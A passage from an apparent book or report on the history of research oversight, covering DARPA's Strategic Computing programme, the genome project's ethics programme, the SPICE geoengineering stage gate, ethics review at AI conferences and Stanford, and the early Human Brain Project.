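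Weizenbaum had allowed that it might be good for people to stop sorting cheques by hand, and had asked how far to go and what people would give up. The comparison with writing is a good answer to anyone who would reject computers because some people will misuse them, but he had not done that. Nor does it help decide whether a government should pay for a particular machine. In his reply, Weizenbaum predicted that technologists could and would build the robot that the authors had meant as a joke, and added that it fitted naturally into the world they recommended. Neither side returned to the question of who would pay.

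### A race that its sponsors doubted

On the date of that issue, President Reagan signed the act that funded Strategic Computing. The programme belonged to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities and companies for research that might have military uses.

Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper, two founders of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, wanted different things from it. Roland and Shiman describe Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, as a believer in machine intelligence who wanted to strengthen the underlying technology and let others find uses for it. Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on military applications because he thought neither Congress nor the armed services would pay hundreds of millions of dollars without visible products.

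Neither man was very worried about Japan. Both had visited and concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States and heading in the wrong direction. But Congress was alarmed. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, compared the danger to what Japanese firms had done to American carmakers, and recommended that DARPA spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. Cooper appealed to this fear. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, and he admitted that he had visited Japan specifically to gather material for the argument.

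Feigenbaum appears to have believed in the race. Cooper had examined the evidence for it and disagreed, but used the argument anyway. An outsider who wanted to check the argument in 1983 would have had trouble, because the officials best placed to correct it were using it to ask for money.

### Three applications and how they were to "pull"

DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (DARPA, 1983), is dated 28 October, the day after Weizenbaum's review. It illustrates the need for smarter machines with a radar from a recent war that was meant to follow every aircraft it detected. Enemy pilots learned to approach in groups of four and then split in four directions, and the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all. Engineers at home needed several days to write new software and fly it out, and DARPA wanted computers that could adapt on the spot.

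The three applications it chose all depended on expert systems, programs that apply an expert's knowledge as if-then rules. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 a second.

| Application | What it would do | Computing it would need, by DARPA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Travel up to 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h, and report what it found | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, plus 10 to 100 billion instructions a second for vision |
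| Pilot's associate | Take over routine chores, detect faults early and converse with a combat pilot | Several thousand rules just to monitor basic flight systems, processed perhaps 100 times faster than was then possible |
| Battle management for an aircraft carrier group | Guess the enemy's intentions, compare responses, and draft orders once the commander had chosen one | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second |

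The applications were supposed to "pull" the technology forward. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h has to recognise the edge of a road in time to stay on it, which determines how fast its vision program must run and therefore how powerful a computer it needs. The vehicle would need a computer hundreds of times faster than the most powerful conventional ones, which ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second. The computer also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt, and these limits set targets for the chip designers. Once researchers had built the vision system, other people could use it for something else.

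This gave the engineers clear targets, but it reversed the usual order, in which a machine is built to solve an existing problem. DARPA selected the applications partly for how much new technology they would require, and partly so that all three armed services would have a stake. It was willing to replace the land vehicle with an underwater one, or the naval system with one for the army, which would have been harder if it had started from a military problem.

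The budget fits this reading. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million over five years, including $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Of the $295 million for those first three years, the applications would receive $48 million (16%) and the technology base $159 million (54%). Most of the rest would go to infrastructure such as networks and research machines.

DARPA's milestone timelines showed a series of increasingly difficult demonstrations and the technologies that had to be ready for each. DARPA left the 1987 and 1988 budgets open so that it could set them based on progress. This resembled a stage gate, except that DARPA would judge its own progress and expected to revise the plan.

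### Killer robots and nuclear war

The main organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of an electronic discussion group about nuclear war at a Xerox laboratory in California. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote the group's assessment of the plan in 1984. According to Roland and Shiman's summary, CPSR's members had two objections.

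One objection was that the applications controlled the programme, so researchers who worked on chips or theories of thought would be helping to build weapons that killed without human direction. DARPA described its vehicle as a scout, but CPSR expected it to become a robot tank and asked who would program its rules of engagement and how it would tell enemy soldiers from friendly ones or from children. This objection concerned the programme's purpose, so making the machines more accurate would not settle it.

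The other objection was about reliability, above all about nuclear war. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a proposed defence against nuclear missiles that would have to react within minutes. Critics argued that nobody knew how to write such a complex program without errors, and that an error might start the war the system was meant to prevent. Ornstein thought AI, which had been "full of false promises and hype", would make matters worse.

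Strategic Computing and Star Wars were separate programmes, and Cooper's defenders could fairly say that CPSR conflated them. But DARPA's plan for Strategic Computing gave the critics grounds for connecting them. In it, DARPA listed missile defence among the possible uses of the programme's battle management technology, and wrote that missile defence would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, in conditions that would be very hard to predict.

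DARPA and CPSR agreed about more than they admitted. In DARPA's story about the radar, a computer failed as soon as an enemy did something its designers had not foreseen. DARPA concluded that the military needed more adaptable computers, while CPSR concluded that nobody should trust computers with such decisions. They differed over whether anyone could know in advance that an adaptable machine would adapt correctly. CPSR's argument was much stronger against automated missile defence than against the pilot's associate, which a pilot could test in a simulator and overrule in the air. Nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack, and a president might have no time to overrule the computer.

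Cooper gave his best-known response to such worries at a Senate hearing on missile defence. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether the president would have time to decide before the system fired. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden answered that he did not want the missile programme "in the hands of a man like you". In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky accuses the Defense Department in general of "blustering responses". Jacky campaigned against military AI, but the description is accurate here.

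Cooper privately agreed with the senators that Star Wars would not work. To get rid of technologies that he did not expect to succeed in his lifetime, he moved DARPA's missile defence research into a new office outside the agency, and concern about Strategic Computing gradually faded. CPSR had little to do with the move. According to Roland and Shiman, its opposition even raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon, where officers liked the idea of walking war machines. Most computer scientists accepted the funding, and one told a conference in 1985, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money."

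### Reviewers without a veto

The Pentagon had commissioned its own review in January 1983, led by Lederberg, who had doubted Weizenbaum's ability to predict which inventions were dangerous. His task force's job was to list promising military uses of the technology and advise on how to introduce them. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), which resulted from the review, called DARPA "absolutely right" to build the programme around three specific problems.

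The Task Force's members disagreed substantially about whether autonomous vehicles, a leading application, would be any use in combat. They left the disagreement unresolved because it "transcends the charge to the Task Force". The Pentagon's terms of reference thus excluded doubts that some of its own experts held about the purpose of the vehicles.

They warned that a laboratory expert system might have 100 rules and take a day to respond, but one used in a life-or-death situation would need 10,000 rules and have to respond within a second. Extracting that many rules from human experts, they added, might cost more than everything else combined.

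Two members went further in signed appendices, which Roland and Shiman describe. Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation, which designed military systems, thought that the armed forces needed "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve" more than faster computers. His point applies to the radar, since a simple way for troops to change its software in the field might have solved that problem without machine intelligence. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's System/360 computers, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He proposed promoting the powerful microcomputers that the commercial market was already developing instead. Roland and Shiman judge that he had identified an important trend that DARPA missed.

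Brooks and Everett had the expertise to question the plan but no authority to change it. Congress had already been funding the programme for a year when their dissent appeared in December 1984. Congress had its own adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment, which published a study of information technology research in 1985. The office could inform the committees that controlled the money but could not stop a project.

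### How machine intelligence dropped out of the plan

DARPA weakened the "pull" within a year of starting the programme. Kahn quarrelled with Lynn Conway, the computer scientist he had recruited to run it with him, and by November 1984 the agency had a new office for applications, separate from the people developing the technology. Roland and Shiman observe that the applications now had to pull the technology over an institutional wall.

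Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research. It never produced the machine intelligence it had promised, although some of the component technologies were remarkable successes. Its managers dropped the parts that had not worked, kept the stronger ones, and continued under the name "high performance computing". They replaced the goal of machine intelligence with a set of "grand challenges" in computing.

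In this account, the managers changed course because of what they learned from their own failures and successes. The demonstrations deserve some credit for this, because they made failure hard to miss. The change does not vindicate CPSR, whose members objected to autonomous weapons whether or not they worked, and DARPA never accepted that objection. The change also showed little about outside review. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history in 1992 but later withdrew its support, because a new manager thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one.

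Strategic Computing has a mixed record on the four checks. It had specific reasons, at least for its three applications, and DARPA set technical targets that could be missed. DARPA also expected the programme to strengthen the economy and make major wars less likely, but these promises were harder to test, because no demonstration of a robot vehicle could have disproved them. The argument about Japan could have turned out to be false, and Kahn and Cooper thought it had, but this did not affect the funding. Brooks supplied the comparison with alternatives, but he did so too late and had no power to act on it.

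Congress had the power to refuse. Its members could have asked DARPA to show that Japan was ahead, or to explain what the army would do with a driverless scout that it could not do with a cheaper one. Battista instead asked why DARPA was not spending more. Britain's research council had used the same kind of power ten years earlier, after hiring a sceptic to examine the evidence, but its refusal lasted too long. Because of the race argument, Congress hurried to approve the programme, and sceptics could only put their objections in appendices.

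## Review tied to research money and publication, 1990–2026

The sceptics of Strategic Computing had to volunteer their doubts, and Congress was free to ignore them. Since 1990, some research funders, universities and scientific conferences have tried to make such questions routine by tying them to things researchers need, such as grants and publication. The oldest large example comes from genetics, and a British climate project later tested a stage gate. A leading AI conference and an American university began their own experiments in 2020.

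### The genome project's ethics budget

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, mapped and sequenced human DNA. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy funded it. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, was the first director of the NIH's part. At a press conference in October 1988, he announced that some of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. *Adapt or perish?*, an article on European research funding, calls this promise sudden and unexpected.

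Watson had reason to expect opposition. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) point out in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* that eugenics had led American states to sterilise people on a large scale and had helped inspire the Holocaust. New genetic tests might also expose healthy people to discrimination by insurers and employers.

The result was ELSI, a programme on the project's "ethical, legal and social implications". It was an early *embedded ethics programme*, meaning ethics and social research funded by and carried out inside the project it studies. The NIH's genome centre gave ELSI 3% of its annual budget at first and 5% from 1991. The Department of Energy added 3% of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that setting money aside would show whether the department deserved to be taken seriously. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal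 minimum for the NIH. By the end of the 1999 financial year, the two agencies had spent more than $76 million on the programme.

By September 1991 the money had paid for 25 research grants and ten conferences. A working group of lawyers, ethicists, geneticists and doctors set up task forces on privacy and insurance, and grant-holders drafted policies, including a "genetic privacy act" by George Annas of Boston University. Scholars in the field have since published thousands of articles and books.

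Participants in a 1991 workshop chose four priorities for this research: when and how doctors should introduce genetic tests, how people could keep their genetic information private, how to prevent discrimination by employers and insurers, and how the project might change ideas of disease, normality and humanness. The first three are safety questions, and all four assume that the sequencing will go ahead. ELSI researchers had little reason to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere in medicine, because their grants came from a percentage of the sequencing budget.

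They also had no power to refuse, and events in 1996 showed how little independence they had. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the working group, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference in its budget and position statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had limits because it was "not a free-standing commission". Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the genome centre. He thought it absurd to spend 95% on sequencing and 5% on the social consequences, and suggested a 50:50 split.

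Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy commissioned an outside evaluation. The evaluators found the group's mandate "too broad to be satisfied by any single body" and recommended a separate federal committee on genetics policy, attached to the health secretary's office. Congress had protected the programme's money but not the group of advisers. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group had stopped advising either agency.

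Watson later said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked", a remark quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. A sponsor with a defensive motive can still pay for good work on privacy, and Collins considered the programme critical to the future of genomics. But nothing in Dolan and colleagues' history suggests that it changed what the project sequenced or how fast. Even so, *From reading to writing genomes* describes ELSI as a template for funders in the United States and abroad, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later had its own ethics programme.

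### SPICE and the balloon that never flew

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) investigated whether people could cool the earth by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. It had a budget of £1.6 million, according to The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project*. The full system would have pumped particles up a pipe 20 km long. To learn how wind affects such a pipe, the engineers planned to tether a balloon at a height of 1 km and pump water up to it at 100 kg an hour.

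Slides published by the National Academies describe this test both as a balloon spraying water over Cambridgeshire and as the UK's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. A reviewer who accepts the first description has almost nothing to examine, because the water could hardly hurt anyone. The second description raises the question of whether anyone should develop the technology.

The funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), required the test to pass a review, called a stage gate, before it could go ahead. The oversight panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from a civil society group. The team had to show that the test was safe and legal, explain its purpose clearly, describe how others might later use the technology, and arrange to find out what the public thought. In 2011 the panel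 was satisfied that the test was safe and legal but wanted more work on the other three requirements, and EPSRC postponed the test.

These conditions went further than the genome programme's priorities because they required the team to discuss the purpose of the technology as well as the risks of the experiment. Members of the public also treated these as separate questions when researchers consulted them. Almost all were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the technology.

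In 2012 the scientists cancelled the test themselves. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, said in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* that the money belonged to EPSRC, which had told them not to proceed without its approval. "We've had enough of waiting," he said. A patent dispute also contributed. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies expert comment to journalists, thought that not having cleared the review gate was sufficient reason "in its own right" to postpone the test.

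The gate therefore explains the delay, but only part of the cancellation. Without it, the balloon might well have flown before the patent became an issue. EPSRC never had to announce and defend a refusal, and a funder with no deadline for its decision can end an experiment by wearing out the people who want to run it. The gate covered only the field test, so SPICE's laboratory and desk research could continue.

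Later geoengineering tests raised the possibility that scrutiny drives research out of public view. According to UC Santa Cruz (2024), the advisory committee for Harvard University's SCoPEx project spent almost three years designing and applying rules for an outdoor experiment. SCoPEx cancelled a test flight in Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, opposed it. Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) quotes one of the lead investigators: "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that publicly visible experiments have met strong resistance while similar work advances in less visible settings. The committee member proposed making review more predictable. That would help only if researchers who avoid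 review also face a penalty, such as losing their funding.

### Reasons and harms in machine-learning papers

To judge whether review has changed AI research, it helps to know how often researchers discussed purpose or harm when nobody required it. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand, starting with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights and adding other values as they found them. They also graded, on four-step scales, how well each paper connected its work to a need in society and how fully it discussed possible harm.

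| Connection to a need in society | Papers | Discussion of possible harm | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 68% | None mentioned | 98% |
| Need named, connection not justified | 17% | Harm mentioned only | 1% |
| Connection partly justified | 11% | Harm discussed | 1% |
| Connection rigorously justified | 4% | Discussion adds to understanding | 0% |

Only 15% of the papers gave any justification for the need they claimed to serve, while 96% appealed to performance and 77% to novelty. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. For 40% of the papers, two readers graded each one independently, and they agreed substantially on both scales.

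Birhane and colleagues chose the most cited papers because they show what the field rewards. That is a good reason, but these papers are not typical, so the percentages don't describe machine learning as a whole. Conference papers are also short, and someone who invents a faster training method may reasonably find it odd to name one social need. This excuses some of the 68% of papers that mention no social need more easily than the 98% that mention no possible harm. A method with many uses is likely to have some bad ones, and a sentence about them takes little space.

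Later researchers have used software to examine far more papers. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues applied lists of words for ten values to 226,600 abstracts published from 2013 to 2022. Discussion of seven of the ten values increased in AI-related subfields, but computer vision, for example, still emphasised performance, generality and novelty. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic methods and found that these missed subtly expressed values.

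Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, applied a trained classifier to 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They judged that 12% had a main research question about society, and they found no clear trend over the decade. This figure measures something different from the earlier 15%, because it combines safety questions with use goals, covering work on fairness and safety as well as on healthcare or hate speech.

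Markus and colleagues also compared papers by the makeup of their teams. Among teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, 35% of papers had a societal question, against 8% among teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers. Yet these purely technical teams wrote 49% of all the sentences about society in 2014 and 71% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 26% to 4%. Computer scientists may simply have become more thoughtful, but the shift also means that the people who build the systems now write most of what technical papers contain about the consequences.

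### NeurIPS asks its authors about harm

NeurIPS required papers for its 2020 conference to include a statement of broader impact, covering good and bad consequences. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, with varying precision and certainty, and some recommended ways to reduce the harm.

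The rule therefore got researchers to write about subjects that were almost entirely absent from the most cited papers of the previous two years. But Markus and colleagues, summarising this research, report that many authors opted out or wrote very little, and that many statements stressed benefits and avoided critical discussion of risks.

Authors have an incentive not to describe a serious danger, because doing so gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, found a similar problem with research funders, whose application forms refer to public benefit and the needs of society and so give applicants little incentive to mention harm. Some theorists also had a more innocent difficulty, because they often could not tell what others would do with their work.

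NeurIPS has since replaced the separate statement with a question in a checklist. In the version reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. They may answer "not applicable" if the work has no such effects, but must explain why. According to the instructions, much of the research will be foundational and not tied to any application. The examples of harm include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and loss of privacy, and the suggested remedies include limiting access to a model and monitoring its misuse. These all concern safety, and an author can complete the item without considering whether anyone needs the capability.

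In 2021 the conference also adopted ethics guidelines, accepted several papers on condition that their authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes several ways to organise ethics reviews. Conferences can rely on their ordinary reviewers, who may lack the training, or on senior editors. They can also send doubtful papers to a separate ethics committee, so that only its members need thorough training.

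Reviewers with this power often use it on narrow matters. FAccT (2025), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, reported that its reviewers and editors had raised ethical concerns about 45 papers, most often because authors who had studied human subjects did not mention approval by an ethics committee.

The best evidence on whether such objections change research comes from ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 submissions that a reviewer had flagged for an ethical concern. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers traced 446 of these that reappeared in public. When they compared the two versions of each paper, they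 found that 217 had no changes related to the concern and another 153 had mainly changes to how it was described. Only 76 (17%) had changes to methods or procedures, such as removing information that identified people or adding safety tests.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then withdrew the concessions after rejection, when another conference would choose new reviewers. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers".

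The finding that 83% of authors left their methods unchanged may understate the effect of ethics review. The study starts from papers whose reviewers no longer had power over the authors. It excludes the other 641 papers, whose authors had the most to gain from satisfying a reviewer, and anyone who abandoned a project because of an objection. Some of the objections may also have been mistaken. On the other hand, some of the 17% who changed their methods might have done so anyway. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier ethical objections when they resubmit, and having conferences review a project's ethics before authors collect data.

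### Stanford holds back the grant

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, examines research projects before they start. American universities already had review boards for experiments on people, but under federal rules those boards are to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Most AI research involves no human subjects as the law defines them, so the boards often decline to review it.

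In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the new review they designed and ran. Researchers who apply to the university's institute for AI attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal, describing the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and how the design of the research will address them. The institute first judges the proposals on merit and sends a faculty panel those it would like to fund. At least two panel members read each one, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel included philosophers, sociologists, historians and doctors as well as computer scientists. It meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, clears some, and asks the other researchers to respond. The institute releases no money until the review is complete. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final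 decision.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, or 39% of the total. Three of the small ones went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal.

One of the large proposals was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and the researchers agreed to design them for use with a teacher in the room and to test them with diverse groups of students. The panel came close to asking about the project's purpose, since it wanted to know whom the tutors would serve and who would lose out.

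The panel required less of a project to detect stress in people at work, whose technology repressive governments and employers could use for surveillance. The researchers first promised to protect their data, but this didn't address how buyers might use the technology once it was on sale. They then agreed to explain the importance of the privacy features in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, although employers could use the technology to monitor staff without reading the papers.

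Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. Because so few replied, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at 37% to 77% according to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name specific changes. An engineer who studied wellbeing in buildings was considering making privacy the main research question. Another researcher thought the panel's comments might have changed the project if they had come before the team collected its data.

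These are good results for a one-page form and some letters, but they have weaknesses that Bernstein and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The study does not show what the researchers would have done without the review, and a few of them had applied to the programme because of it. The researchers were also judging their own conduct in a survey run by the people who had just cleared their grants, although people from outside the review conducted the interviews.

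By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute whose grants it reviews. The researchers or the panel had identified bias as a risk in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and greater inequality in 60%. One team was building software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while filling in the form that someone could use the software to invent poisons. The team consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help, which led the panel to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI did not say how many proposals the panel had opposed or researchers had redesigned, so the first-year survey remains the main evidence of what the review changes.

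Stanford HAI was replying to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic computing research, which had asked for advice on a similar requirement. In August 2022, Congress had ordered the NSF to revise its instructions within 24 months so that proposals would cover ethical and social considerations where applicable. Under the law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Research Ethics*, applicants may state that they can foresee no such problems, and the NSF's director decides how much the answers count.

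The NSF was still collecting advice after the deadline had passed. In July 2026 it proposed a general revision of its grant rules. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists a selection of the main changes, which includes a wider power for the NSF to end a grant because of "changes in priorities" but no ethics requirement. A funder can thus have broad power to refuse funding without any duty to consider the social effects of what it funds.

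### Timing, independence and power to refuse

| Arrangement | When reviewers became involved | Who they were | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome ethics programme | From the start of the project | Scholars and advisers paid from the project's budget | Nothing |
| SPICE stage gate | After funding, before the field test | A mixed panel advising the funder | The field test, if the funder agreed |
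| NeurIPS impact rules | After the research | Conference reviewers, using the authors' own account | Publication at that conference |
| Stanford's review | After merit review, before the grant | Faculty colleagues at the same university | The grant, if the institute agreed |

The evidence from Stanford and ICLR fits Collingridge's argument that change is easy early on. An author who has finished the experiments can easily rewrite a paragraph, but may have to start again to fix the data. The genome programme shows that starting early is not enough, because its researchers were at work before most of the sequencing was done but had no way to affect it.

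None of the reviewers were fully independent. The genome advisers answered to the managers of the project they studied, and Stanford's panel keeps its first comments anonymous to protect relations between colleagues. The SPICE panel had the widest mix of outsiders and set the strictest conditions. That may be a coincidence, since geoengineering was far more controversial than most AI research was in 2020.

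The power to refuse seems to have mattered even when nobody used it. Stanford's panel supported every proposal in its first year, but researchers whose proposals it sent back made commitments to get funded. ICLR authors made concessions while reviewers could still affect their scores, and often forgot those concessions afterwards. Promises made under such pressure need checking later, which is why Stanford's panel planned to revisit each project in its annual report to the funder.

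The reviewers used this power almost entirely on safety questions. At Stanford, the institute decides which proposals have merit before the panel checks them for harm. Neither has the job of asking whether a school would gain more from another teacher than from an AI tutor. Of the four arrangements, only the SPICE gate required researchers to account for a technology's purpose before testing it.

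All of them also depend on researchers needing someone else's money or approval. A company that pays for its own research and keeps the results private needs neither, so it can set its own conditions for going ahead. AI developers now do this in published rules called safety frameworks.

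## Simulating a brain: Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, 2005–2024

The Human Brain Project was a European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and became famous for its plan to simulate a human brain on supercomputers. It grew out of Blue Brain, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne to reconstruct small pieces of rodent brain. The European Commission chose Markram's larger project as one of its first two "flagships", ten-year programmes with an expected budget of about €1 billion each.

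The Human Brain Project depended on public money and on data from laboratories it did not control. Less than a year after it began, hundreds of neuroscientists used that dependence to press for a change in its aim. The project's embedded ethics programme was unusually large, but it had much less influence on that aim than the neuroscientists did.

### Markram's three reasons

In a public talk in Oxford in 2009, Markram said that scientists could build a human brain within ten years, and he gave three reasons to do it. The first was that people need to understand the brain to get along with each other. The second was that scientists cannot keep experimenting on animals forever, so they should put what they know into a working model. The third was that mental disorders affect about two billion people, and doctors treat them with drugs that researchers found largely by trial and error.

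Markram therefore did say why he wanted to build a brain. Whether these aims required a simulation is another matter.

The first reason is the weakest one for building a simulation. People already study quarrels and cruelty by observing, interviewing and testing one another. A simulation would help only if researchers could use it to learn something about anger or trust that those methods miss, and a model built up from single cells is very far from explaining either.

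The second reason might hold eventually, because scientists could use a model they trusted to identify experiments not worth doing. But they need recordings from animal tissue to build such a model, and more recordings to check it. *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023), a collection of essays mostly by the project's own ethicists and advisers, includes one by its ethics director, Bernd Stahl, reporting that animal research became a much less pressing ethical issue towards the end. Stahl attributes this to a shift in the project's work and does not suggest that simulations had replaced the animals.

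Mental illness was the strongest reason for simulating a brain. Drugs act on molecules, and a model that covered every level from molecules to mood might show how they affect a patient's despair. But Blue Brain worked mainly at the level of cells, and psychiatry had other ways forward. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024), the final expert review for the Commission, describes a study that compared brain scans of 73 people with depression and 73 healthy people. With a detailed map of cell structure, and without a simulation, the researchers could tell which part of the frontal lobe had lost tissue.

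### From slices of rat brain to a working model

Blue Brain's researchers built their models in roughly four steps:

1. They cut thin slices of rat brain, traced the branches of individual neurons, recorded how each neuron responded to electric current, and sorted the neurons into types.
2. They filled a virtual block of tissue with copies of these neurons, in the proportions and at the depths found in real brains.
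3. They inferred the wiring. Where a branch of one neuron passed close to another neuron, the software could place a synapse, the junction through which neurons signal to each other. It kept only some of these, so that the totals matched the few connections that anyone had measured.
4. They solved equations for the voltage of every neuron, moment by moment.

The third step involved the most guesswork. In 2015 the team published a reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. That many neurons can form 961 million one-way pairs, too many to test. The team had sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape, which gives 3,025 possible kinds of connection, but experimenters had measured only a small fraction of those. The team used general rules to fill in the rest. The result was a model of a typical piece of rat cortex rather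 than an emulation, which would copy the cortex of one particular animal.

For the fourth step, the simplest useful equation treats a neuron as a leaky container for electric charge:

```
C × (change in V per unit of time) = g × (E − V) + I
```

Here V is the neuron's voltage, E its resting voltage, C its capacity to store charge, g how easily charge leaks out, and I the current arriving from other neurons. Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, with a capacity of 100 picofarads and a leak of 10 nanosiemens, and receives a current of 100 picoamperes. Its voltage starts to rise at 1 millivolt per millisecond. A computer that works in steps of a tenth of a millisecond sets the voltage to −69.9 millivolts, recalculates the leak, and repeats. The leak grows as the voltage rises, and at −60 millivolts the two currents balance. If the neuron fires at −50 millivolts, this input is too weak. An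 input of more than 200 picoamperes would make the neuron fire, and the computer would pass a pulse to every neuron connected to it. Blue Brain's much more detailed version divided each neuron into many short pieces, each with its own equation and several kinds of channel that open and close as the voltage changes.

According to Pipa and colleagues, today's supercomputers typically take several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of individual cells. If each second takes five minutes, simulating a day would take 300 days, so researchers cannot use such models to study learning that happens over days.

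Critics doubted that a detailed model would explain anything even if it worked. If a simulated piece of cortex produced the same rhythms as a real one, researchers would still have to find out why, just as they do with real tissue. Many neuroscientists preferred to start from something the brain does, such as recognising a face, and look for the simplest network that could do it. Such a model can explain how recognition works even if it is wrong about every cell. Peter Dayan, who directed the computational neuroscience unit at University College London, told *The Guardian* that the aim of building a larger-scale simulation of the human brain was "radically premature".

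Supporters of simulation reasonably answered that researchers can record from every cell in a model at once and rerun the same second with a single change, which nobody can do in a living brain. The project also planned to compare its models with biological experiments, so that any mismatch would show where data were missing. But when researchers have guessed most of the connections, a mismatch can have many causes, and the model can also match the experiment by coincidence. The critics' objection has held up well so far. Pipa and colleagues found in 2024 that the project's whole-brain models could not yet represent processes such as cognition, and that work on linking cells to behaviour was still at an early stage.

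### The open letter of July 2014

The project divided European neuroscientists from the beginning, and many laboratories refused to join because they thought its approach too narrow. In June 2014 its leaders submitted a plan for the next round of funding that removed a neuroscience subproject along with 18 laboratories.

On 7 July 2014, critics published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. They called the goal of understanding the brain noble and worth a large public investment, but doubted that this project could be the centre of the European effort. They criticised its governance and its lack of flexibility and openness, and asked the Commission to examine both the science and the management before renewing it. If the review failed, they wanted the money to go to neuroscience more broadly, preferably as grants to individual investigators. Unless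 the Commission adopted their recommendations, they said they would not apply to run the "partnering projects" that were supposed to join the core project, and would urge colleagues to join the boycott.

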